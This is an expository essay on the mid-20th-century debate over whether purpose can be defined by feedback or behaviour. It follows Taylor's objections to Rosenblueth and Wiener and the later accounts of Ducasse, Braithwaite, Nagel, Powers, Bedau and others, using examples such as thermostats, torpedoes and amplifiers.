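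Ducasse also explained why people are tempted to find purposes in such processes. In his view, we explain an event by supposing that something else happened which, by a known law, was enough to bring it about. If someone shook the tree, that explains why the apple fell, because ripe apples fall when people shake apple trees.

We can't explain why a plant has moisture by saying that it needs moisture to live, even though it is a law that a plant will live only if it has moisture. The plant's survival comes later and depends on the moisture, so it can't have produced the moisture. We could complete the explanation by adding a gardener who wants the plant to live and believes that it will live only if she waters it. The explanation then relies on a different law, that people are likely to do what they believe is necessary for something they want. The plant's future survival comes into this explanation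 only as something the gardener wants and has a belief about, so the explanation is just as good if the plant dies.

Ducasse had therefore already found a way to explain behavior by its purpose without putting causes in the future. He used the agent's present desire and belief, where the 1943 paper used the torpedo's present error. His solution covers more human behavior, since people can have desires and beliefs about things that send no signals, but it applies to torpedoes only if they have desires and beliefs.

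### Squirrels and nuts

Ducasse applied his definition to a squirrel storing nuts and a prospector digging for gold, two cases he took from Stevenson Smith. He assumed nobody would think that the squirrel believes it will starve next winter unless it stores nuts, or that it already wants to avoid starving then. So its behavior may regulate its food supply but isn't purposive. The prospector's digging is purposive because he wants gold and believes that digging will probably turn some up.

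Ducasse was probably right that squirrels don't bury nuts with winter in mind. The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt later raised squirrels indoors on liquid food and found that they went through the motions of burying their first nuts, even on a bare floor. But the squirrel might still have a more immediate purpose. It may dig because it wants the nut out of sight, much as a child may put on a coat because she wants to go outside, without thinking about avoiding a cold.

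The cat chasing a mouse is a harder case. It would be odd to deny that the cat wants the mouse, but the cat may run round the bush without believing that this will help it catch the mouse. Stephen Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that agents do some things because they take them to be reasonable, and do others unreflectively because they are in fact reasonable. An agent acting unreflectively cares only about the outcome and may not know that there are reasons for its action. If that is right, much animal behavior has a purpose but fits Taylor's belief clause badly.

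Taylor could say that the cat has a tacit belief about its route, like the man's belief about the chair, or that belief comes in degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that the concepts of belief and desire apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and so on down to animals with only weaker analogues of them. This seems more sensible than drawing a sharp line between the prospector and the squirrel. But if weaker analogues are enough for purpose, it is not obvious that every machine lacks them.

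### Could a machine have tacit beliefs?

If the man's failure to test the chair shows that he believed it would hold him, a thermostat that switches on the furnace without testing the pipes might seem to believe that the pipes lead to the room. Taylor surely didn't intend this, so he needed a difference between the man and the thermostat that doesn't depend on whether either has conscious thoughts at the time.

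The man's belief affects many other things he does, whereas nothing in a thermostat has such varied effects. He will put a heavy box on the chair or offer the chair to a guest, and if he learns that it has woodworm he will stop doing all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes desire as a state with several typical effects. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, and to feel and think in certain ways.

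Taylor's definition excludes thermostats, but not every possible machine. An engineer could build a heating system that records what happens when it turns on each of three furnaces, uses the record to choose among them, and stops using one that has failed to warm the room. The system would use the record in some of the ways a person uses a belief about means and ends. The record may still fall well short of a belief, but Taylor's definition doesn't specify how similar to a belief it would have to be.

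Ducasse had said it made no essential difference to his definition whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or purely in terms of neurons and nerve currents. If they turn out to be particular kinds of neural mechanism, an act is purposive if and only if those mechanisms are involved. He said it was a contradiction to call the events of inanimate nature purposive, but only because inanimate nature has no beliefs or desires. On his view, a machine that really had beliefs and desires could have purposes.

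### Does the definition explain purpose?

Taylor's definition of purpose in terms of desire may not help someone who doesn't already understand purpose, because desiring something seems to mean being disposed to act for the purpose of getting it. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) treats desires as dispositions to purposive behavior. Combining this account with Taylor's definition would be circular, because purpose and desire would each be defined in terms of the other.

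One way to avoid the circle is to define desire partly by its effects on feeling and thought, though this suits people better than insects. Another is to define purposive behavior first, without mentioning desire. The same 1980 work discusses a theory of this kind held by Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper. On this theory, an agent acts with a certain purpose if and only if it persists until it reaches the goal and is "docile" (Tolman's word for teachable) with respect to it. An agent persists if it keeps varying its responses when the first does not work.

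Bennett thinks a theory of belief and desire has to be part of a broader theory of goals, because we need to know what kind of behavior makes it reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires. If he is right, Taylor's definition does not replace the cyberneticians' project, and something like that project is still needed, though perhaps done better.

Taylor's definition is still informative, even though it is circular. It implies that someone can keep a purpose after discovering that one method of pursuing it is useless, and that two people can do the same thing for different purposes. It also gives the right answer about the villagers who dance for rain. Rózsahegyi thought Taylor was obviously right about conscious human activity, but had rejected the cyberneticians' special notion of purpose without asking how it might be useful in their own science. That seems a fair assessment of the definition,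 though the cyberneticians had invited the attack by claiming to describe people as well as machines.

### The yawn and the fidget

Taylor's definition also wrongly counts some human behavior as purposeful. Suppose a guest wants his host to notice how late it is, and believes that a yawn would work. Before he decides whether to yawn, he yawns because he is tired. His yawn meets the definition, because he has the desire and the belief and does what he believes will help, even though he didn't yawn in order to send a message.

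The natural fix is to require that the desire and belief cause the behavior, as Ducasse did in 1926. His definition also had three parts, but the third was that the belief and desire jointly cause the act, where Taylor listed only the behavior itself. Ducasse's version therefore correctly excludes the yawn. Alston (1986) reports that the causal interpretation had become dominant among English-speaking philosophers. On that interpretation, explaining an action by its purpose means citing earlier states of mind that plausibly helped to cause it.

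In *Action and purpose*, Taylor (1966) described a shy member of an audience who badly wants to attract the speaker's attention. His shyness makes him fidget and blush, and the fidgeting attracts the speaker's attention. He may even have realized that it would, but he didn't fidget in order to attract it.

Here the desire does help cause the behavior. A defender of Ducasse could say that the belief does not, since the man would have fidgeted anyway. But we can change the case so that the thought of the speaker noticing his fidgeting makes him too nervous to keep still. Now the desire and the belief jointly cause the fidgeting, and he still doesn't fidget on purpose. Ducasse's three conditions are therefore not sufficient either.

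### From a definition to an irreducible idea

By 1966 Taylor held that explanation by purpose cannot be reduced to explanation by causes. For example, saying that a man raised his hand to attract attention does not mean the same thing as any statement about what caused his arm to go up. Taylor also held that people, not desires or other events inside them, bring about their actions.

This was a large change from 1950, when Taylor had broken purpose down into a desire, a belief and some behavior. Even then, he had referred readers to the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite on the problem of using such concepts to explain events. In 1966 he no longer thought that these three things together made up purpose. He still rejected the cyberneticians' main claim, that purpose was a pattern of outward behavior.

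The change made it harder for him to answer Rosenblueth and Wiener's old complaint. They would have denied that a weighted roulette wheel lacks a purpose, so he couldn't have answered them by saying only that purpose is irreducible and the wheel has none. But he could still have said, as he could in 1950, that the wheel has no desires or beliefs. The fidgeting man shows that desire, belief and behavior are not sufficient for purpose, even with a causal link. They might still be necessary, and that would be enough to exclude the wheel.

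Macklin (1969) criticized the book in *Action, Causality, and Teleology*. The book's conclusion is open to doubt, because the fidgeting man doesn't show that purposes aren't causes. If sunlight passing through a glass vase sets fire to a curtain, and the curtain burns a man's arm, the sun caused the burn, but the man doesn't have sunburn. Sunburn is a burn that the sun causes in a particular way, and purposeful behavior may likewise be behavior that desires and beliefs cause in a particular way. The difficulty is to say which way without using the idea of purpose again.

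The causal view also has an advantage when someone has two reasons for the same act. Suppose a woman wants to buy bread and avoid a neighbor, and knows that crossing the road would achieve both. She crosses, but only for the bread. A causal theorist can say that her desire for bread made her cross and her desire to avoid the neighbor didn't. Taylor could only say that her purpose was to buy bread, which is true but is the fact we wanted to explain.

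Taylor's view may have an advantage in answering an argument that Norman Malcolm made in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* in 1968. Malcolm imagined a complete physiological theory of human movement, whose laws would state that whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain state, it makes a certain movement. The laws would not mention desires or purposes, so a man's reason for walking across the room would make no difference to the theory. Malcolm concluded that such a theory would leave no place for explanations by purpose. If those explanations aren't causal, one could answer that they don't compete with physiology.

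But Ducasse had an answer that still treats desires as causes. If a boy shook the tree because he wanted an apple, that remains true even if his wanting the apple was a process in his brain. Physiologists who described that process would be describing his desire, whether or not they used the word.

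## Can better theories of self-regulation meet Taylor's objections?

Even if a boy's desire for an apple is a process in his brain, someone still has to explain what makes that process a desire for an apple. Taylor's 1950 definition takes desire for granted, so it doesn't help with this. Several writers tried to explain goals without assuming desires or beliefs, by defining self-regulation more carefully than Rosenblueth and his colleagues had. Their theories have to deal with five kinds of case that caused trouble in the dispute:

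- A clock breaks down at midnight on New Year's Day, although stopping then was not its goal.
- A compass needle returns to north when someone pushes it, although it doesn't seem to have a goal.
- A machine misfires, and we want to call this a failure without relying on what people wanted from the machine.
- A person looks for something that is absent or doesn't exist.
- The same behavior fits several goals, and only one of them is the agent's.

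### Responses that match their circumstances

G. Sommerhoff, a theoretical biologist, published *Analytical Biology* in 1950, the year of Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener. His idea was that goal-directed behavior suits the circumstances, and would still have suited them if they had been different. He called this "directive correlation." Roughly, a response is directively correlated with a circumstance, with respect to some result, when:

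1. an earlier condition affects both the response and the circumstance;
2. if the earlier condition had been different, within some range, both would have been different; and
3. the new response would still have been the right one to produce the result in the new circumstance.

The house with a thermostat is an example. As before, it needs 4 kilowatts of heat when it is 0 degrees outside and 6 when it is −10. A cold front cools the air outside and, by cooling the house through its walls, also makes the thermostat turn up the heater, so the heating continues to match the weather. A heater stuck at 4 kilowatts would also keep the house at 20 degrees on a 0-degree day, but its output isn't directively correlated with the weather, because it would have stayed at 4 kilowatts on a colder day.

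The definition excludes the stopped clock for the same reason. If the clock had been in a damper room, it might have broken down on December 30, but the new year would still have begun at the same time.

Directive correlation doesn't require feedback, so it covers the snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim. The frog's position before the strike affects both where the snake aims and where the frog is when the snake gets there. If the frog had been farther to the left, the snake would have aimed farther to the left and still hit it.

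But if the frog jumps aside, the snake's aim doesn't produce the result, so that strike doesn't meet the definition. A search for a pin that isn't there doesn't meet it either, since no response would produce the pin. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) points out that Sommerhoff had already defined his terms by what would happen in other circumstances. This doesn't solve the problem, because the definition requires success in those circumstances as well as the actual ones.

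### Many routes to one end

R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher whom Taylor cited in 1950, based his theory on plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances. He introduced it in a 1946–47 paper and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

Suppose a system's starting state *s* and its circumstances *f* together determine what happens next. Braithwaite defined the "variancy" of the behavior with respect to a goal as the set of all circumstances that would lead from *s* to that goal. The behavior is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and more plastic the larger it is. If a cat would catch a mouse whether the mouse ran left, right or under the shed, the variancy includes all three.

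This definition includes too much. A compass needle reaches north from almost any starting position, so its behavior is plastic. The clock would not have stopped at midnight in many other circumstances, so Braithwaite can deny that stopping then was its goal. But if nobody winds it, it will stop eventually, whether the room is warm or cold and however often someone shakes it, so its behavior is plastic with respect to stopping.

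Behavior that fails to reach its goal raises another difficulty. Scheffler argued that on Braithwaite's theory we can identify a goal only from past occasions when similar behavior reached it. In his example, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. That the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared doesn't show that a mouse was its goal, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it wasn't waiting for cream.

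Tugby adds the opposite case, in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but wouldn't catch one if one appeared. Just as the mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, and the cat would go for that instead. Andrew Woodfield, another philosopher, considered adding the condition that no obstacles get in the way. But nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the result, the condition makes the claim empty, since even a stone would catch the mouse if nothing prevented it.

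The same problem comes up with properties that nobody finds mysterious. A wire is live, roughly, if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant something touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Tugby suggests that being directed to a goal may be a real property that explains what a thing would do, and that we can't define it in terms of what the thing would do. But the comparison also helps the cyberneticians, because electricians understand live wires without a perfect definition, and nobody concludes that a live wire has something nonphysical in it.

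### Parts that could vary separately

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed a more detailed theory in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and a 1977 article. He used "plasticity" for reaching a goal from different starting points or by different routes, and "persistence" for making up for disturbances along the way.

As Tugby explains in *Teleology*, Nagel described a system by listing the states of the parts that affect whether it is in its goal state. He used "primary variation" for a change in one part that would take the system out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. A system is "directively organized" if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change so that the system stays in its goal state or returns to it. In mammals, for example, water makes up about 90 percent of the blood. If an animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove more water and its muscles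 release less.

A marble in a bowl also seems to meet this definition, and so does a pendulum, which Taylor had mentioned in 1950. Nagel admitted that the concept of goal-directedness would be superfluous if it applied to nearly every process. He therefore required the controlling variables to be independent, meaning that at any moment the value of one is compatible with any value of the others.

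He illustrated this with the governor on a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the governor's arms at any angle, because no law of nature connects the two. Nobody can disconnect a compass needle's angle from the pull back toward north, because the angle determines the pull. Tugby traces this requirement to Sommerhoff, who could use it to exclude the needle too.

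In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau objected that it isn't clear which variables Nagel had in mind. He tried several possibilities:

- If any two variables may be the independent ones, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- If both must be forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
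- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the system that regulates water in the blood doesn't qualify, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood separately.
- If the disturbance must be independent of the response, no working thermostat qualifies, because a thermostat makes the response match the disturbance.

In his 1977 version, Nagel allowed the disturbance and the response to depend on each other if the system itself brought this about. Bedau answered that a bowl with a marble in it does this too, because the marble no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

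Nagel could reply that smashing a bowl is different from disconnecting a governor. A heater disconnected from its thermostat can still run at any power, whatever the temperature of the room, but a smashed bowl leaves no separate device that could push the marble. This looks like a real difference between two kinds of system, and it is close to Perry's idea that a disturbance should release a separate reserve of energy. But it doesn't explain why having such a separate device should give a system a goal.

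Tugby also mentions the option of accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Nagel already held that directive organization comes in degrees, depending on how many disturbances a system can make up for. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the needle and the weighted roulette wheel, so they would probably have liked this answer. But it doesn't solve Nagel's problem, because the concept would still apply to nearly everything.

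### A goal inside the system

William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, put the goal inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that cybernetics failed to transform psychology partly because a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* misled psychologists. The diagram shows an "input" entering the system from outside, which psychologists took to be a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. The input is actually a reference signal, like the voltage from the helmsman's wheel in Rózsahegyi's example.

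Machines get their reference signals from outside because people have to be able to set them. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on Powers's theory, gives the example of a car's cruise control. If the driver sets it to 65 miles an hour and the car is going 70, the system subtracts 70 from 65, gets −5, and reduces the fuel. A human driver can do the same thing by watching the speedometer, but has no button that a passenger can press to change his target speed. Powers held that in organisms, reference signals come from inside, and another name for such a signal is "purpose."

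His equations also show how well a system controls something. Suppose the temperature outside the house drops from 0 degrees to −10, which with no extra heat would cool the house from 20 degrees to 10. Let *x* be the number of degrees it actually cools. Suppose that for each degree of cooling, the thermostat turns the heater up enough to warm the house by *G* degrees. The extra heat makes up for *Gx* of the 10 degrees, so:

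*x* = 10 − *Gx*, and therefore *x* = 10 / (1 + *G*)

Engineers call *G* the loop gain. (Powers gives it a minus sign when the feedback is negative.)

| Loop gain | House when it is −10° outside | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | 4.0 kW |
| 1 | 15.0° | 5.0 kW |
| 4 | 18.0° | 5.6 kW |
| 30 | 19.7° | 5.9 kW |

The house never quite gets back to 20 degrees, because the remaining difference keeps the heater turned up. But the difference can be very small. In Powers's experiments, people used a control stick to keep a bar of light in place on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down. Their loop gain was typically at least 30.

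The last row of the table also shows a problem with the behavioristic method. When it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the heater's output rises by about 2 kilowatts, or 0.2 kilowatts per degree, which is the rate at which the house loses heat. Someone who recorded how the heater's output depended on the weather would measure the house's insulation and learn almost nothing about the thermostat.

Powers called this a "behavioral illusion" and gave the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. The angle of the head depends precisely on the bug's position, but this relation comes mainly from the geometry of light, not from the bird's nervous system. If Powers was right, an observer who wants to find the goal should look for whatever stays nearly constant when it ought to have changed, rather than study how output depends on input, as in the behavioristic method.

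### The theories and the five cases

The table shows how each theory handles the cases.

| Case | Directive correlation | Braithwaite's plasticity | Nagel's theory | Powers's control theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | No goal | No goal of stopping at midnight, but a goal of stopping | No goal | No goal |
| Compass needle | No goal, if the variables must be independent | Goal of pointing north | No goal, if the independence condition works | No goal, because it has no separate reference signal |
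| Misfiring machine | No account of failure | Often a new goal | Often a new goal | Failure, if the reference signal stays the same |
| Absent goal | Not covered | Covered only by what would have happened | Covered only by what would have happened | Covered by the reference signal, at least in simple cases |
| Multiple goals | Often several goals | Often several goals | Often several goals | Usually one, but not always the one we expect |

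Control theory excludes the needle only if we look inside it. The equation for the house also applies to two springs side by side. If a weight stretches one spring by 10 centimeters, adding a second spring that is four times as stiff reduces the stretch to 10 / (1 + 4), or 2 centimeters. Nobody would say that the second spring has a goal. The springs and the needle lack a separate part that senses a quantity and another that compares it with a reference signal, but we can't tell this from their outward behavior.

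The misfiring machine is a problem for Braithwaite and Nagel because, as Bedau notes, a faulty system can be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. By their definitions, the goal of the toilet tank with the jammed valve becomes the overflow level. Nagel could say that the goal must be a state distinctive of this kind of system, but he would then need a way to identify that state without considering what people use toilet tanks for.

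In control theory, the tank's set point is its reference signal. Measured against that set point, the tank with the jammed valve has failed, but a tank with a badly adjusted float has not. Similarly, a person in one of Powers's experiments could decide to hold the bar slightly above the mark. The experimenter would record an error, although the person was doing what he meant to do.

A reference signal can exist even when the goal doesn't, so it could guide behavior as the idea of a pin guides someone searching for one that isn't there. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams likewise proposed that a feedback system uses an internal representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial.

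We still need to know what makes a signal stand for one thing and not another. In a thermostat, a certain voltage can stand for 20 degrees because the sensor produces that voltage at 20 degrees. This can't be how Hobbes could think of squaring the circle with a ruler and compass, since no such construction ever produced a signal in him. Perhaps he combined signals for circles, squares and equal areas. But then most of the explanation would have to come from a theory of how people combine ideas.

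Control theory deals well with some cases of multiple goals. A thermostat that keeps a kitchen at 20 degrees also keeps the butter soft, and it does both in the same range of weather, so on Braithwaite's theory it has both goals. Holding a candle under the thermostat shows what it controls. The heater shuts off, the kitchen gets cold and the butter hardens, but the thermostat's own temperature stays high. The thermostat therefore controls its own temperature, which is a clear answer, though not one that many people who buy thermostats would think of.

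People are a harder case because they do one thing for the sake of another. A driver may slow down because it has started to snow or, as *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests, to annoy a passenger. Powers proposed a hierarchy of control systems in which higher systems set the reference signals of lower ones. The driver could then have the same reference signal for speed in both cases but different reference signals at higher levels. An observer might be able to tell the two cases apart by having the passenger say how much she is enjoying the slower ride.

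Overall, control theory does best on the five cases, but most of its advantages come from facts about what is inside the system. Rosenblueth and Wiener ruled out such facts when they insisted that purpose must be recognizable from the act itself.

### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau thought making systems more complicated would never solve the problem of the marble in the bowl. He imagined a pendulum with a steel bob, a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and saw no reason to think it had a goal. He thought such things lack goals because their behavior isn't good for anything.

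To support this, he imagined two situations in which a marble in a bowl would be useful. In one, an animal has an organ like the bowl and marble, and stays balanced by keeping the marble at the bottom. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface to check whether the surface is steady. In both, the marble rolls exactly as before, but now it has a function and is part of a goal-directed system.

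By "good for," Bedau meant roughly that something promotes the interests of a thing that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because it helps the plant survive and flourish. A whirlpool in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, but water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Some philosophers would object that this brings values into science. Bedau replied that we can investigate whether a plant is healthy much as we investigate other matters of fact.

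Bedau's proposal helps most with the clock and the needle. Stopping at midnight does the clock no good, and a piece of lodestone turning on a thread in an empty cave benefits nobody. A compass in a hiker's hand is useful, but Bedau could say that it belongs to a larger system that includes the hiker. The proposal also helps with a misfiring machine, since a jammed toilet tank wastes water. But counting that waste as a harm brings back the human purposes that the cyberneticians were trying to leave out, as Taylor had said would happen.

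It doesn't clearly distinguish having a purpose from serving one either. Bedau counted a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed partly because it benefits the people who use it, and a torpedo benefits a navy in the same way. People also don't always pursue what is good for them. A man who walks a mile in the rain for a cigarette has a goal, although the cigarette will harm him. We could say that he thinks it will do him good, but then we are again explaining his goal by what he believes.

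### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock took nearly the opposite approach to Powers. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), they hold that the direction in goal-directed behavior comes from outside. A goal-directed thing is inside a larger physical structure, which they call a field, and the field guides it wherever it is. A bacterium swimming toward food needs internal machinery to detect the food and to swim, but that machinery contains no information about where the food is. That information comes from differences in the food's concentration from place to place.

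*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal it. The beetle uses the Milky Way to keep straight on rough ground at night. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound of the ship.

Field theory treats plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition, which makes it easier to allow for failure. A torpedo that got caught in kelp before reaching a ship was still following the ship's sound. Field theory also helps with simple cases of multiple goals, because an experimenter can remove one field at a time, such as the light or the heat from a bulb.

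The theory excludes the clock too, since no field guided it toward stopping at midnight. But the compass needle fits the theory almost perfectly, because the earth's magnetic field surrounds it and turns it toward north from nearly any position. Babcock and McShea treat gravity as a field that directs smaller bodies toward larger ones, so they would presumably accept both the needle and the marble. Anyone who shares Taylor's view of the roulette wheel will think the theory includes far too much.

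The theory also gives us no reason to say that a torpedo has gone wrong when it follows a decoy, because the decoy's sound is a field too.

Absent goals are harder still to explain, because a pin that isn't in the room produces no field, and neither does a planet that doesn't exist. For people, Babcock and McShea appeal to fields inside the organism, such as feelings that influence thought and movement. That may be correct as psychology, but they would still have to explain what makes a feeling direct a search for a pin. Powers faced the same question about signals.

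### What happens after failure

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from a problem much like that of the clock that eventually stops. Scientists often describe a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into. If that were all a goal was, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and an animal's main goal would be to die. Goals also usually stop motivating us once we reach them, but an attractor continues to hold the system, as the bottom of a bowl holds a marble.

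They therefore consider the whole course of an action, including what happens afterward. The behavior has to begin in relation to the goal. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note, the walk was not directed at finding it, though bending down to pick it up is directed at getting it. The behavior must also be able to adjust to disturbances and obstacles. Finally, how it ends has to affect what the agent does next. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else, while one that fails tries again, changes its method or gives up and pursues another goal.

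These goals form a rough hierarchy. In one of their examples, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, then goes to a shop and finally to a café. His response to each failure helps show what he wants. If he had accepted a cola from the refrigerator, we would have concluded that any cold drink would do. Observing these responses is a useful way to distinguish between multiple goals, and it does not require a single successful outcome.

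They apply the theory to a mistake that babies make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. Then, while the baby watches, the adult hides it in place B. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again.

One experiment found that babies looked at other people more just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they had expected to find something. Psychologists also told Barandiaran and Rama that babies sometimes go straight on to search in B, though the two researchers found little published evidence of this. If babies often do so, that would be good evidence that their goal was the toy all along, and that reaching for A was a mistake by their own standard. An observer who considered only where the babies reached might conclude instead that their goal was to reach A.

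Of the later accounts, this one helps most with misfiring. A broken washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever is not trying again, because the result of each cycle makes no difference to what it does next. The account also excludes the clock and the needle, because neither does anything further once it comes to rest.

It explains absent goals less well. Barandiaran and Rama describe a musician who still practices, dreaming of playing in a concert hall that has since been demolished. They say the hall can still act as an attractor because it shapes what the musician does. That describes the case well, but it doesn't explain how his present habits can be directed at that hall rather than a similar one across the street. The obvious explanation is that he has the demolished hall in mind.

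An engineer could also build a robot that looked for a bottle in several places, changed its method when it failed and eventually gave up. Barandiaran and Rama would deny that this was enough. In their view, an agent's goals ultimately serve to maintain its own network of habits, which would otherwise fall apart. They think a machine normally gets its goals from its designer or user and has nothing at stake when it fails. This is close to Jonas's objection, except that they add habits and skills to the things an agent has to maintain. Their view has as much difficulty as Jonas's in explaining people who knowingly die for a cause, since death ends their habits too.

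## Which side did later philosophers think had the better of it?

Most philosophers who later discussed the exchange agreed with Taylor that the 1943 definition was wrong, but fewer adopted his own definition. Research on feedback continued much as before. The philosophers' verdicts are hard to compare because some judged the definition of purpose, some the behavioristic method, and some the whole project of studying machines and organisms together.

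### The first ten years

C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff published "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" in 1950, the year of the exchange, in the sociology journal *Social Forces* (*Publications of Russell L Ackoff*, 2006). Nahas notes that they, like Taylor, soon saw how much the cybernetic account resembled those of earlier behaviorists.

Churchman and Ackoff belonged to that tradition. Both came from the University of Pennsylvania, where the philosopher Edgar Singer had long taught that an observer can find mind and purpose in behavior. Churchman later used a stove to explain his approach. Many knob positions will boil a pot of water, so they differ physically but have a common product. A cook can choose among them, and if one burner fails she can use another. A thermostat connected to a single furnace has only one response to cold, so by this standard it shows much less purpose than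 the cook.

This changes the definition of purpose but keeps the behavioristic method, because an observer can watch the cook try different knobs. Churchman and Ackoff therefore probably disagreed with the 1943 paper's definition rather than its method.

Adrian Moulyn objected to the method of the discussion. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), which reused the title of Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, he suggested that the discussion had overlooked "the psychological side of the problem." This is a little unfair to Taylor, whose rejoinder had defined purpose by desire and belief. Rosenblueth and Wiener had excluded psychology on principle, by insisting that purpose be recognizable from the act, so a critic had to show that the principle was mistaken.

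Members of Wiener's circle were much more enthusiastic. Nahas quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote in 1951 that cybernetics was "the greatest single shift in human thinking since the days of Plato and Aristotle," partly because, in his view, it finally resolved the problems of teleology. Bateson was judging the whole program, and few philosophers agreed with him.

Israel Scheffler discussed the theory in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. Rózsahegyi reports that he argued a final state can't send signals before it occurs, so the cyberneticians' goal had to be an object that exists the whole time, such as the ship.

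That reading makes the theory consistent but exposes it to Scheffler's difficulties about missing goal-objects and multiple goals. Scheffler raised similar difficulties for Braithwaite's more careful theory, so he evidently didn't think better wording would have saved the 1943 definition. His arguments support Taylor's objections, but they don't show that purpose consists of desire and belief.

### What both sides took for granted

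Nahas writes that by 1968 philosophers interested in explanation and teleology already regarded the 1943 paper as a classic. He cites an article from that year by Larry Wright, who later developed his own theory. A classic in philosophy is often a paper that people keep arguing against, so this reputation is better evidence of the paper's influence than of readers' agreement with it.

Rózsahegyi, who partly agreed with Rosenblueth and Wiener about human purposes, thought in 1969 that they had confused a question about method with a question about what exists. An engineer may find it useful to explain a torpedo's turns by the collision they lead to. If someone asks how a collision that hasn't happened yet can govern those turns, Rózsahegyi would answer that people had it in mind when they built the torpedo. On this view, the torpedo's operation is one stage of a longer human activity, and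 considering the machine by itself leaves out the rest.

This is not entirely fair to the 1943 paper, which explained each of the torpedo's turns by its error at that moment. But that error doesn't explain why the torpedo has a mechanism for reducing such errors. To explain that, we have to mention the torpedo's builders or, in the case of a frog, natural selection.

In 1970 William Wimsatt, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued that neither side had examined the concept of feedback itself, which had by then passed into everyday speech. Taylor and Scheffler, he said, had instead attacked "black box" behaviorism and the word "teleological."

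The diagnosis explains why the two sides so often seemed to talk past each other. Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends or purposes of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. If Rosenblueth and his colleagues had called the torpedo "error-correcting" instead of "teleological," Taylor would have had little reason to object. Still, Wimsatt's summary puts slightly too much weight on "teleological," because the stopped clock and the weighted roulette wheel were counterexamples to the definition of "purposeful."

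Wimsatt complained that feedback had never received the critical attention it deserved. One problem, for which Nahas refers readers to Wimsatt's paper, is that the 1943 definition of negative feedback mentions only what an observer can see from outside. A simple amplifier illustrates the problem.

Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by *A*. An engineer now sends a fraction *B* of the output back and subtracts it from the incoming signal. If *u* is the signal and *y* is the output, then:

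*y* = *A*(*u* − *By*), and therefore *y* = *u* × *A* / (1 + *AB*)

If *A* is 100 and *B* is 0.09, the output is 10 times the signal, since 100 / (1 + 9) = 10. An amplifier without feedback that multiplies by 10 produces the same output from any given signal. The two devices' outputs differ only when something changes inside them, for example when age halves the strength of the amplifying part.

| Amplifier | Output ÷ signal when new | Output ÷ signal when the amplifying part has lost half its strength |
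|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 |
| With feedback | 10 | 9.1 |

Feedback makes a real difference, but nobody can detect it just by sending signals through two new amplifiers and recording what comes out. A cybernetician could try to count the aging as another input, but an experimenter who wants to weaken the amplifying part has to look inside the box to find it.

If this is right, the strict behaviorist can't always tell which behavior is teleological in the 1943 sense. This is a problem for the behaviorist's method even if having a goal is only a matter of feedback, so it is independent of Taylor's objections.

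### Consequences and desires

Two books of 1976 set the terms for much of the later discussion. In *Teleological Explanations*, Wright held, roughly, that a thing does *B* for the sake of *G* when:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*; and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition is close to Perry's requirement, almost sixty years earlier, that a response occur because of its result. It excludes the clock that breaks down at midnight, since coinciding with the new year isn't why the clock stops. It also excludes the weighted wheel if nobody rigged it, because the lead would pull the heavy side down whatever the result.

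So Wright's theory supports Taylor about the 1943 definition but not about machines, because it mentions neither desires nor beliefs. If a torpedo has a certain steering mechanism because such mechanisms bring torpedoes to ships, its turns can meet both conditions. The theory can also accommodate a search for a pin that isn't there, since opening drawers tends to turn up pins even if it fails today. The villagers' rain dance is harder for the theory to accommodate, because dancing has no tendency to bring rain.

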